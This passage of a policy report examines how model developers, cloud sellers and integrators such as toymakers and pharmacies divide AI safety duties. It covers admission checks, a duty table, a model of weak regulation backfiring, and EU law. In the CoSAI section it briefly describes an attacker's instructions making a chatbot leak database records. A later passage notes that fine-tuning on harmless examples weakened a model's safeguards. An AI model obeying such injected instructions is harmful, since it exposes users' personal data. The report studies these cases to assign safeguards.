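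If safety depends heavily on the toymaker, the developer has more reason to find out who the toymaker is. Park (2026), PIRG's president, objects to AI companies handing child safety to businesses nobody knows anything about. OpenAI can reasonably expect FoloToy to make its bear safe, but OpenAI should check that FoloToy can do so before children use the bear.

### Comparing the ways to admit developers

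A developer can combine the four methods in the table, and most large ones already do.

| Method | What it can detect | What it costs honest developers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up with usage rules | Invalid payment cards and, if the form asks, products that their makers admit are for children | A few minutes | Anyone who ignores the rules or never reads them |
| Identity or organisation check | Fake companies, and banned ones that return under the same name | Documents, some privacy, and exclusion for people without an accepted document | Real companies with unsafe products; borrowed identities; resold access |
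| Review of each application | Dangerous plans and missing safeguards; bad answers, if the reviewer tries the product | Days or weeks of delay, and disclosure of business plans | False descriptions, later changes, and failures that a short test doesn't trigger |
| Approved access to a sensitive capability | Applicants with no good reason to use it or with poor security | Long applications, and refusals for some independent researchers and small firms | Dishonest employees, stolen passwords, and customers that pass the results to others |

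An identity check would not have stopped Kumma, because FoloToy was a real company. But it would have been useful after the suspension if FoloToy's owners had tried to open an account under another company's name, because the developer could have compared the people and addresses behind the two companies.

Reviewing the application could have caught Kumma only if the reviewer had talked to the bear for long enough. When the WSB-TV reporters asked the Alilo bunny where to find matches, it refused to answer. Asked a similar question on another occasion, it said they are usually in a kitchen drawer near the stove. If a toy gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in ten, a reviewer who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while one who asks 30 times, in separate conversations, has about a 4% chance.

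Honest developers may worry about who reads their application, because the company reviewing it may be working on a similar product. The company should keep its reviewers separate from its product teams and collect only the information it needs for the safety decision.

Asking applicants whether children will use their products takes very little effort by comparison, and it is useful even though some will lie. The developer can use honest answers to decide which products to examine. A false answer is a simple reason to close an account, because it is easier to prove that a toymaker ticked "adults only" than to argue about whether its toy bear "endangers" anyone.

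These checks protect people only if every official route includes them. A company that one seller turns away can try another, so the developer should require its cloud sellers to ask the same questions and share the names of suspended customers where the law allows. Cloud sellers can ask such questions, as Amazon did in 2025 when it required new customers to describe their intended use before they could send requests to Claude on Bedrock.

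### Approved access for sensitive capabilities

Some abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, are dangerous enough that a developer may not want to offer them to everyone who accepts its rules.

Honest experts often need the same help as criminals. A security team has to know how an attack works to defend against it, and a vaccine laboratory works with dangerous viruses. If the developer refuses everybody, these experts lose a useful tool.

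An application for approved access should cover the work, the named people who will do it, and how the organisation protects its accounts. A hospital's security team might get permission to search for flaws in the hospital's own systems for six months. The hospital's chatbot for patients shouldn't get the same access. A team that tests computer networks also doesn't need help with nerve agents, so the developer should approve only the particular ability the work requires and keep the other safeguards on.

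A famous employer is weak evidence that an applicant is safe. Large organisations have more passwords to steal and more employees who might misuse access. A careful researcher working alone may pose little risk but fail a check designed for companies. Developers could let such researchers apply through a university or professional body that vouches for them. This would admit more honest researchers, though developers would depend on how carefully that organisation checks its members.

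### A worked example of tiered admission

Under tiered admission, the developer asks few questions about small, harmless products and more as the number of users or the possible harm grows. The table shows one version with invented thresholds. Each stage includes the questions from the stage before it and adds more.

| Possible harm | Up to 100 users | Up to 10,000 users | More than 10,000 users |
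|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a recipe app | Contact details, purpose and age of users | Proof of the company's identity | A named safety contact and a way for users to complain |
| Serious, such as a pharmacy assistant or a talking toy | The same, plus proof of identity and consent from every participant or parent | The company's test results; a reviewer tries the finished product | An independent test, and all complaints so far |
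| Extreme, such as advanced hacking | Approved access for named people and a stated task | A fresh approval for each organisation | Not available |

Suppose a new company wants to sell a talking toy fox for children aged 3 to 6. It fills in the form in five minutes and states the age group. The developer lets the company start building at once but limits it to 10,000 requests a day. If each fox sends 100 requests a day, that is enough for a trial with 100 families who know the toy is experimental.

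The company then wants to sell 5,000 foxes, which would need 500,000 requests a day. It has to ask the developer for a higher limit, which gives the developer a chance to review the product. The company sends its test results and two foxes. A reviewer spends about ten hours on them, including several conversations of an hour or more. She also switches a fox off and on partway through, because KERO reports that the GoLabs panda kept its memory of earlier conversations and that restarting it did not restore its safeguards.

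The toy fox does well for the first 25 minutes in testing, then explains where parents keep knives. The developer leaves the limit at 10,000 requests, and the company shortens the toy's memory, adds a filter and resubmits it. The delay might cost a month of sales, which is a lot for a small company, so it should know the questions and the test method before it orders 5,000 foxes from a factory.

Once the company wants to sell more than 10,000 foxes, an independent tester repeats the work and the reviewer reads the complaints from the first buyers. If the second test goes well, the developer raises the limit to 500,000.

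The workload looks manageable because few products need this treatment. SoylentNews (2026) reposted an article that counted more than 1,500 AI toy companies registered in China by October 2025. If each company submitted one toy to the same model developer, spending ten hours on each toy would take about 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people. Repeat tests and companies in other countries would add to this, but it would still be far less work than reviewing every developer who builds on the model.

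Some companies will try to avoid the questions by misdescribing their product or by spreading their requests over many small accounts. The developer can check whether accounts that declared a product for adults use system prompts that address young children, and whether several accounts share a payment card or nearly identical instructions. Where it can't read the requests, it has to rely more on the checks before launch.

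### Companies that go elsewhere

Strict admission rules can also push a toymaker to a less careful developer, or to a model it can download and run itself. The toy may then be no safer, and the developer that refused the toymaker can't monitor how the toy behaves. This is a good reason to help companies fix their products before refusing them, but it doesn't justify supplying a model for a toy that has failed its tests.

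A shop can check toys regardless of which model they use. After the November 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the listings PIRG had flagged. Amazon then began to require brands that sell AI toys to get approval first, as 24tv.ua's *Amazon прибирає з продажу іграшки зі штучним інтелектом через загрози для дітей* reports. The toys must suit the child's age and comply with privacy law, and parents must be able to control what the child does and what data the toy collects. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* describes the change as a response to investigations by NBC News and PIRG.

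Amazon can buy the finished toy and test it as a child would use it, which a model developer rarely does. But a brand that Amazon rejects can still sell through other shops. A maker can also change the model or system prompt over the internet after Amazon approves the toy, without changing anything on the box. Amazon could require brands to report such changes, and it could also buy a few toys each month without telling the manufacturer and retest them.

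## Dividing safety work between the companies

After a developer approves an integrator, the two companies still have to agree on who does which safety work. OpenAI's rules made toymakers responsible for protecting children, but FoloToy's bear was already on sale when PIRG found that it would discuss topics unsuitable for them. Selling through a cloud provider adds another company that may assume someone else is doing the safety checks.

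Three hypothetical harms from the pharmacy's assistant help to compare the possible ways to divide safety work. In the name mix-up, the model confuses two medicines with similar names in every product that uses it. In the wrong-leaflet case, a parent asks about a child, the pharmacy's search finds the adult leaflet, and the model accurately repeats the leaflet's dose, which is too high for the child. In the long-conversation case, the model's answers become less careful after hundreds of messages, and the pharmacy's app keeps each conversation open for months.

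### The case for the integrator

The integrator knows who uses the product and what for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains why the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't. Companies that build a system for a single purpose can usually foresee its harms. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm, and later uses change the product itself. In the pharmacy's case, the developer didn't choose the leaflets or decide that parents would use the app.

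Assigning most duties to the integrator also gives an injured person one obvious company to complain to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a legal argument with a similar result. If the law treated an AI system like an employee, the company that deploys it would be liable for the system's entire share of the fault, as an employer is for its staff.

This division works well for the wrong leaflet, which the pharmacy could correct in an afternoon, but badly for the name mix-up. The pharmacy can block that pair of names once it knows about the mix-up, but every other integrator has to discover the fault separately, and none of them can retrain the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the people using a system may not know about limitations that companies further up the chain have already found. In the long-conversation case, the pharmacy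 can limit the length, but without the developer's test results it has to guess the right limit.

### The case for the developer

Only the developer can change the model, and one correction can reach every product that uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are therefore best handled in the model, such as the risk that it reproduces sensitive data from its training. Otherwise, each integrator would need its own safeguard. Developers also generally have more expertise and money than integrators.

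A developer can also notice patterns across its customers. If 50 pharmacies each receive one complaint about the same two medicines, each pharmacy may attribute its complaint to chance, but a developer that hears of all 50 will suspect the model.

Another argument is based on insurance. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a California judge's 1944 reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The paper applies this reasoning to companies that deploy AI as well as those that train it, but a large developer can spread the cost over far more customers than a small deployer such as a pharmacy can.

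The developer is clearly the right company to fix the name mix-up. But to prevent the wrong-leaflet error, it would have to check every customer's documents or forbid all medical products, including the good ones. It can train the model to stay careful in long conversations, but it may not know that the pharmacy keeps them open for months. It can also see much less of what happens across customers when a cloud seller runs the model and shares little information with it.

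### The case for least cost

Duties can instead go to whichever company can prevent each harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this rule from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. It adds that when several companies can each reduce a harm, any company that would lose nothing from the harm is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

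Suppose 500 integrators use the model for medical questions. Correcting the name mix-up would cost the developer $200,000, while separate fixes would cost each integrator $5,000, or $2.5 million in total, so the developer should do it. The pharmacy should correct the leaflet search, which would cost it $2,000. The developer would spend $10,000 on the same work because its staff would first have to learn how the app works.

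Both companies need to work on reducing the harm from long conversations. Suppose better training would prevent 60% of the dangerous answers and a limit on conversation length would prevent 70%. If the two measures work independently, together they would prevent 88%.

The drawback is that somebody has to know these costs, and each company has a reason to exaggerate its own. Dividing responsibility after an injury is even harder. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that each company's contribution is difficult to prove when one supplied the data, another trained the model, a third fine-tuned it and a fourth deployed it. It suggests borrowing from the law on cleaning up polluted land, where each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise.

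ACT | The App Association, a trade group with many small software companies among its members, also wants responsibility to fall on the companies with the knowledge and ability to reduce risk. Its members would benefit if larger companies took on expensive duties, but the principle is sound, and least cost is the only one of the three approaches that divides responsibility sensibly for all three harms. The companies need to apply the least-cost approach before launch and write down the result, because after an injury each will want to divide responsibility differently.

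### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is the most detailed attempt so far to write down such a division. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS Open, and CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on May 26, 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers and each layer into components. Its principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component. It distinguishes accountability (answering for the result) from responsibility (doing the work).

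The table applies the layers to the pharmacy's assistant, using this report's names for the companies.

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Medical rules, policies on use, staff training | The organisation using the AI | Policy, list of risks, training records, audits |
| Information | Patients' data, consent, where data came from | The organisation; the developer | Privacy assessments, descriptions of data sets, consent records |
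| Application | The app, its safety systems and its links to other software | The integrator; any supplier of agent software | Design documents, safety tests |
| Platform | The service that runs the model | The cloud seller; the developer | Security audits, filter settings, list of model versions |
| Model | Training data, training and testing | The developer | Model card (a description of the model's tests and limits), results of attempts to break its safeguards |

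CoSAI illustrates the layers of responsibility with an attack on a customer-service chatbot. An attacker's instructions get past the chatbot's safeguards and make it reveal personal data from a connected database. The developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such instructions and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping each customer's system separate from the others. The integrator should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared a response.

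But the framework doesn't always follow its own principle, since three of its five layers list two accountable parties. For models bought through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, it marks the customer's part in the information, application and platform layers as "shared". It also treats responsibility for retrieved documents as shared in these services, so no single party is accountable for the wrong leaflet.

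CoSAI makes the developer accountable for content filtering, assigns the work to the organisation using the AI, and gives the cloud seller only a supporting role. But when a model is offered through a cloud seller, the seller normally runs the filters, and the developer may not know their settings.

CoSAI wrote the framework mainly for organisations whose own staff use AI, and it fits a public app less well. Its single "End User/Organization" column covers both the pharmacy and the woman asking about her tablets. For systems that only provide information, the framework gives the main accountability to the "end user or organization" because a person starts every action. A company could read this as holding the woman accountable for trusting a wrong dose.

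Responsibility for responding to an incident is also unclear. The deploying organisation has to maintain procedures, and the cloud seller has to report incidents on its platform. But CoSAI doesn't specify who detects, contains and removes a problem that crosses several layers. It only includes that question as a sample prompt for an AI assistant. It also leaves the consequences of neglecting a duty to laws and contracts. The pharmacy can use the framework's list of components and evidence, but it has to name the missing responsible parties itself.

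### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI's guidance for the most advanced models offered by API focuses on what the developer should do. Before release, the developer should tell integrators which uses are appropriate, what the model's limits are and how to reduce the risks. After release, it should monitor the model in use, including the risks of combining it with other models, and notify partners of significant incidents. It should also give integrators and consumers a way to send feedback, and decide in advance when it would restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it.

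Under the guidance, the developer should have a way to hear about the name mix-up, warn the pharmacies and limit medical use if necessary. The guidance covers the wrong leaflet in much less detail. It describes integrators' role in anticipating risks as "crucial", but this checklist doesn't set out their duties. Partnership on AI has written separately about application developers and companies that host models, with a focus on open models.

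Under the guidance, the developer should also monitor use, but it doesn't specify who should do this when a cloud seller holds the records. In that case, the companies need to decide in their contract who reviews flagged requests. Partnership on AI itself describes basic incident-reporting practice as "still emerging", and the checklist sets no deadline for a warning.

### How a rule on the integrator can make the developer do less

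Dividing duties also changes how much safety work each company chooses to do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer compares AI to a food-safety system that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no rules for their suppliers. The suppliers may then check less because the restaurants have to inspect everything anyway.

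Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out when this could leave a product less safe than having no rule at all. Their model has a regulator, a developer and an integrator. In its simplest form, safety is a single number, and the companies act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the integrator or both.
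2. The developer brings the model to a safety level *d* and pays for that work.
3. The integrator raises the level to *s*, the safety of the finished product, and pays for the increase.
4. The product earns revenue that rises with *s*, and the companies share it.

Either company can also refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. Suppose the revenue equals *s*, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Then:

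developer's profit = 0.5*s* − *d*²

integrator's profit = 0.5*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next small amount would cost the company as much as it earns from it. That cost is twice the amount of safety the company has already added, and its share of the revenue is 0.5, so each company stops at 0.25. The finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the integrator to deliver at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the requirement makes it less safe. Because the integrator must reach 0.4 by itself, the developer can stop doing safety work. The developer does this because it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, while a lower one has no effect.

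| Rule | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Integrator must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Integrator must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and integrator 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A stricter rule on the integrator alone makes the product safer, but the integrator then does nearly all the work and earns nothing. When both companies must meet a suitable minimum, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did without any rule. Each would have liked the other to do more from the start, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so without a rule requiring it.

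Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule on the integrator backfires whenever costs have this squared form and the companies share the revenue. In a revised version of the paper, they extend the result to companies that invest in both safety and performance, as long as one doesn't interfere too much with the other. They find that a rule on the developer alone never backfires, but rules on both companies can if they fall mainly on the integrator.

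The result assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that everyone knows the costs, that the companies obey the rules, and that the integrator can make up for any safety work the developer skips. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A pharmacy can add a filter or run more tests, but it can't replace the trained refusals of a model it rents. If the developer neglected those, the pharmacy might be unable to meet its safety minimum and would have to withdraw, and the developer would lose the revenue. The effect is therefore most plausible for work that either company could do, such as testing or filtering medical answers. A developer also has to consider its reputation and its other customers.

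Nobody has shown that a real rule has had this effect, and Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law. The model is still a good reason to distrust an agreement that leaves all the testing to the integrator. The developer's usage rules can act as a minimum standard that binds only the integrator, unless the developer also accepts duties that somebody can check.

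### A table of duties for a medical-advice app

The table below divides the work for the pharmacy's assistant, which uses a model bought through a cloud seller. The pharmacy hires a fourth company, an outside clinical tester, because neither the developer nor the cloud seller is likely to know enough about medicines to check the pharmacy's work. The deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

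| Duty | Who does it | Who checks it | Evidence passed on | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model on medical questions and long conversations | Developer | Pharmacy, with its own questions | Model card, results, known weaknesses | 30 days before a new version replaces the old one |
| Confirm that the cloud copy matches the developer's own | Cloud seller | Developer | Comparison for the exact version | Before launch and after every server change |
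| Run the content filters | Cloud seller | Pharmacy | Current settings and the names of those who may change them | Before launch; 14 days' notice of changes |
| Choose and update the leaflets | Pharmacy | Clinical tester | List of leaflets with dates, and sample searches | Before launch; within 2 days of an urgent medicine warning |
| Test the finished app and set the conversation limit | Pharmacy | Clinical tester | Questions, correct answers and every failure | Before launch and after every major change |
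| Provide age checks, warnings and emergency numbers | Pharmacy | Clinical tester | Recordings of the screens on each type of phone | Before launch and every redesign |
| Watch the traffic for signs of misuse | Cloud seller | Developer | Totals by type of misuse, without conversations | Monthly |
| Collect complaints and pass on suspected model faults | Pharmacy | Developer | The answer, model version and settings, without the user's name | 24 hours if someone could be seriously hurt; otherwise monthly |
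| Warn about a newly found fault in the model | Developer | Cloud seller, which confirms that customers received it | Description and temporary protection | 24 hours if someone could be seriously hurt |
| Correct the fault | Developer | Pharmacy, by repeating the failed questions | New version and test results | A date agreed within 7 days of the report |
| Switch off a dangerous feature | Pharmacy | Cloud seller | Time of the shutdown, and results of a practice run | Within 1 hour |
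| Give notice before retiring the model | Developer | Cloud seller | End date and a replacement to test | 6 months before |

In this table, both companies are responsible for addressing the harm from long conversations, but each has a separate task. The developer measures when the model becomes less careful, and the pharmacy uses the result to set its limit. If the table listed only "long conversations: shared", each company could wait for the other to act.

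Each company's evidence has to show that it has met its own safety duty. CoSAI's minimum for a cloud seller includes a SOC 2 report, which is an outside audit of a company's controls. A good report is useful, but it doesn't show that the cloud copy of the model gives the same dose as the developer's own copy. The pharmacy needs the comparison in the table's second row to check that.

The companies should also agree on what happens when evidence doesn't arrive, so that a missed deadline leads to more than another reminder. The pharmacy shouldn't launch if the comparison is missing, and it should keep the affected feature switched off if the developer gives no date for correcting a fault.

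A small pharmacy probably can't persuade a large cloud seller to sign this table. It can still go through the seller's standard terms and note which term covers each row. If no term covers a row, the pharmacy has to do that work itself or leave the feature out. For example, if the seller won't promise notice of filter changes, the pharmacy has to rely on its daily tests to catch them.

### What contracts can and can't settle

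A contract can make each row an obligation between companies. It can give the pharmacy the right to see test results, let the developer suspend a dangerous product, and require each company to carry insurance. It can also include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses.

In this channel the pharmacy may have a contract only with the cloud seller. If the developer promises the cloud seller a warning within 24 hours, the pharmacy may have no right to demand that warning. The companies can put matching duties in both contracts, or all three can sign a short agreement that covers everything in the table.

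None of these agreements binds a woman who takes a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice. She didn't sign them, so the companies can't use them to take away a claim that the law gives her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that a contract divides responsibility between the companies but not towards the person harmed. She may have separately accepted the app's terms of use, but the law may limit what those terms can take away. Which companies she can sue depends on the law where she lives.

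*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording the pharmacy as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make it responsible for parts it can't control. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a clause saying "the customer is responsible for all outputs" ends its own liability. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that if an integrator such as the pharmacy strips out a model's safeguards, it should take on more of the liability and the developer should carry less.

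Contracts do settle who bears the cost in the end. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the woman $500,000, and the pharmacy had promised to cover such losses. If the pharmacy has only $100,000 and no insurance, the developer bears the other $400,000. Suppose instead that the court orders the pharmacy to pay, and its contract limits claims against the cloud seller to a year's fees, which are $20,000. The pharmacy can then recover no more than that under the contract, even if the cloud seller's filter caused the harm. Before signing, each company should compare the worst injury the app could plausibly cause with the amount the others could actually pay.

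## What the law requires of each company

A developer, a cloud seller and an integrator can divide their work by contract, but the law also gives each of them duties. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how those duties relate to one another. It also applies to companies based elsewhere that offer models or systems in the EU.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

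Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that contains its own or another company's model. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

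If the pharmacy's assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model and the pharmacy is the downstream provider of the assistant. The pharmacy is also the deployer because it operates the assistant. It would still be the provider if it had paid a software firm to build the assistant and offered it under the pharmacy's name. The woman asking about her tablets has no duties under the Act.

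The Act's roles are harder to apply to cloud sellers. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, so a cloud seller that passes on another company's *model* doesn't clearly count as one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles. Companies can also change roles, as *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes, and an integrator that does so may take on much heavier duties.

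### What integrators must be told about a model

Since August 2, 2025, *Article 53* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for companies that plan to build on them. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may protect trade secrets. Providers that publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

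Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the usage rules, the release date and the software needed to run it. *Annex XII*, an unofficial copy that reproduces part of the list, also lists the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the longest text it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

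The list doesn't include refusal rates, filters or known failures. The Act requires test results in a separate set of documents, which authorities can request but integrators can't. The pharmacy should therefore rely on the developer's broader duty to explain the model's limitations, and ask specifically how the model behaves in long conversations or with similar medicine names. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) expects an integrator to use the developer's documents for its own risk assessment, so anything the developer omits can also be missing from the integrator's assessment.

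### When an integrator takes on a high-risk provider's duties

The Act's heaviest duties for products apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding whether a person gets a loan. Others are part of regulated products, such as certain medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and show before release that it meets the Act's requirements.

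Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on one that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies one, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. A July 2026 amendment to the Act specifies that this help includes technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

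This exception is less useful to a company that supplies only a model. Under a separate paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the words "AI model" to that paragraph. It also introduced fines for breaching either duty, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

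### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new model. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (February 2025) described the amount of fine-tuning required as uncertain. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

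The threshold is a third of the computing power the developer used to train the model, a figure an integrator often can't find out. If the integrator can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace it with 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

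The test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Neither these methods nor training on the 100 harmless examples that weakened Llama 3's safeguards would come close to the threshold.

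A lower threshold would not solve this by itself. For most models, the provider's duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. A company could meet all of these duties without restoring any of the model's refusals. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone everything.

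| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model providers, including documentation for integrators |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; labelling of generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
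| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, has reminded its members that the delay doesn't cover the transparency rules. The new bans also matter to integrators that don't offer anything high-risk. They cover a photo app if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned images from it and its provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The Omnibus suggests refusal training, filters and abuse detection, among other measures. Some of these need the model developer's help, so the app's provider should ask which ones come with the model.

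High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore delay these duties by launching in November 2027. The delay may not last long if the company rents its model, because the developer will eventually retire that version, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

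The pharmacy's legal duties depend on what it says its assistant is for. An assistant that gives only general information about medicines is probably not high-risk. If the pharmacy intends the assistant to advise individual patients on treatment, EU law may treat it as a medical device, and the high-risk duties could then apply from August 2028.

### A bank that fine-tunes a model

Suppose a bank in the EU rents a model from a cloud seller, fine-tunes it on past conversations with customers and offers it as an assistant under its own name. The bank is both the assistant's provider and its deployer. It must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI and take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. The assistant answers questions about cards and fees, so it is not high-risk.

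The bank's fine-tuning does not make it the model's provider. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. If the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. The bank trains on 100 million tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

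A year later, the bank adapts the system to assess whether individual customers can repay a loan, which is a high-risk use. The bank is the provider because it built the system and uses it under its own name. Article 25's rule on changed purposes would matter if the bank had instead bought a finished general assistant and started using it for loans.

| What the bank does | Its role | Main duties | From |
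|---|---|---|---|
| Answers customers' questions | Provider and deployer of an ordinary system | Make clear that it is an AI | August 2026 |
| Assesses individuals for loans | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test, document, keep logs, ensure human oversight, assess effects on people's rights | December 2027 |
| Retrains the model with more than a third of the original computation | Also the provider of a model | Document the changes and the new training data | Already applies |

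The bank does its own conformity assessment of the loan system, without an outside body. Teichmann notes that, as the deployer, it must keep the logs for at least six months. It also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier, the cloud seller, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. A&O Shearman calls companies in the bank's position the "squeezed middle", because their customers and regulators may demand assurances that they can't get from their suppliers. The bank should get the agreement before it builds the loan system, since it may be unable to comply otherwise.

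The supervising authority also depends on the channel. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or another company in the same group also developed the model. National authorities supervise most products built on another company's model. The financial regulator, for example, will normally supervise the bank's loan system.

### Product liability in the EU

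A company can follow the AI Act and still owe money to someone its product has injured. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law, so a claimant also needs to check the national version.

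The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer consented to its inclusion. Components can be intangible, so a model probably qualifies. A cloud service that the product needs to work may also qualify.

Under the directive, a customer injured because of the name mix-up could claim against both the pharmacy and the developer, and recover the full amount from either. In the wrong-leaflet case, the developer would have a defence, because a component maker isn't liable for a defect that comes from the design of the finished product.

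The customer might not know which part failed. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules matter more because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

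The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who pays a fee because of the bank's assistant would need another kind of claim.

A company whose chatbot gives a wrong dose could still argue that the answer is just bad information, and the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The comparison with a chatbot seems weak, because software generates the answer and software is now explicitly a product, but courts have yet to settle the point.

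### Two cases, against a deployer and a supplier

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned the kind of financial loss the directive leaves out. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

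Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

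The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier shared the blame. But it shows that a deployer can expect little protection from blaming the software for a mistake. California later passed a related law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

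*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether liability for an app could extend beyond its developer to companies further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. Two former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google had later rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

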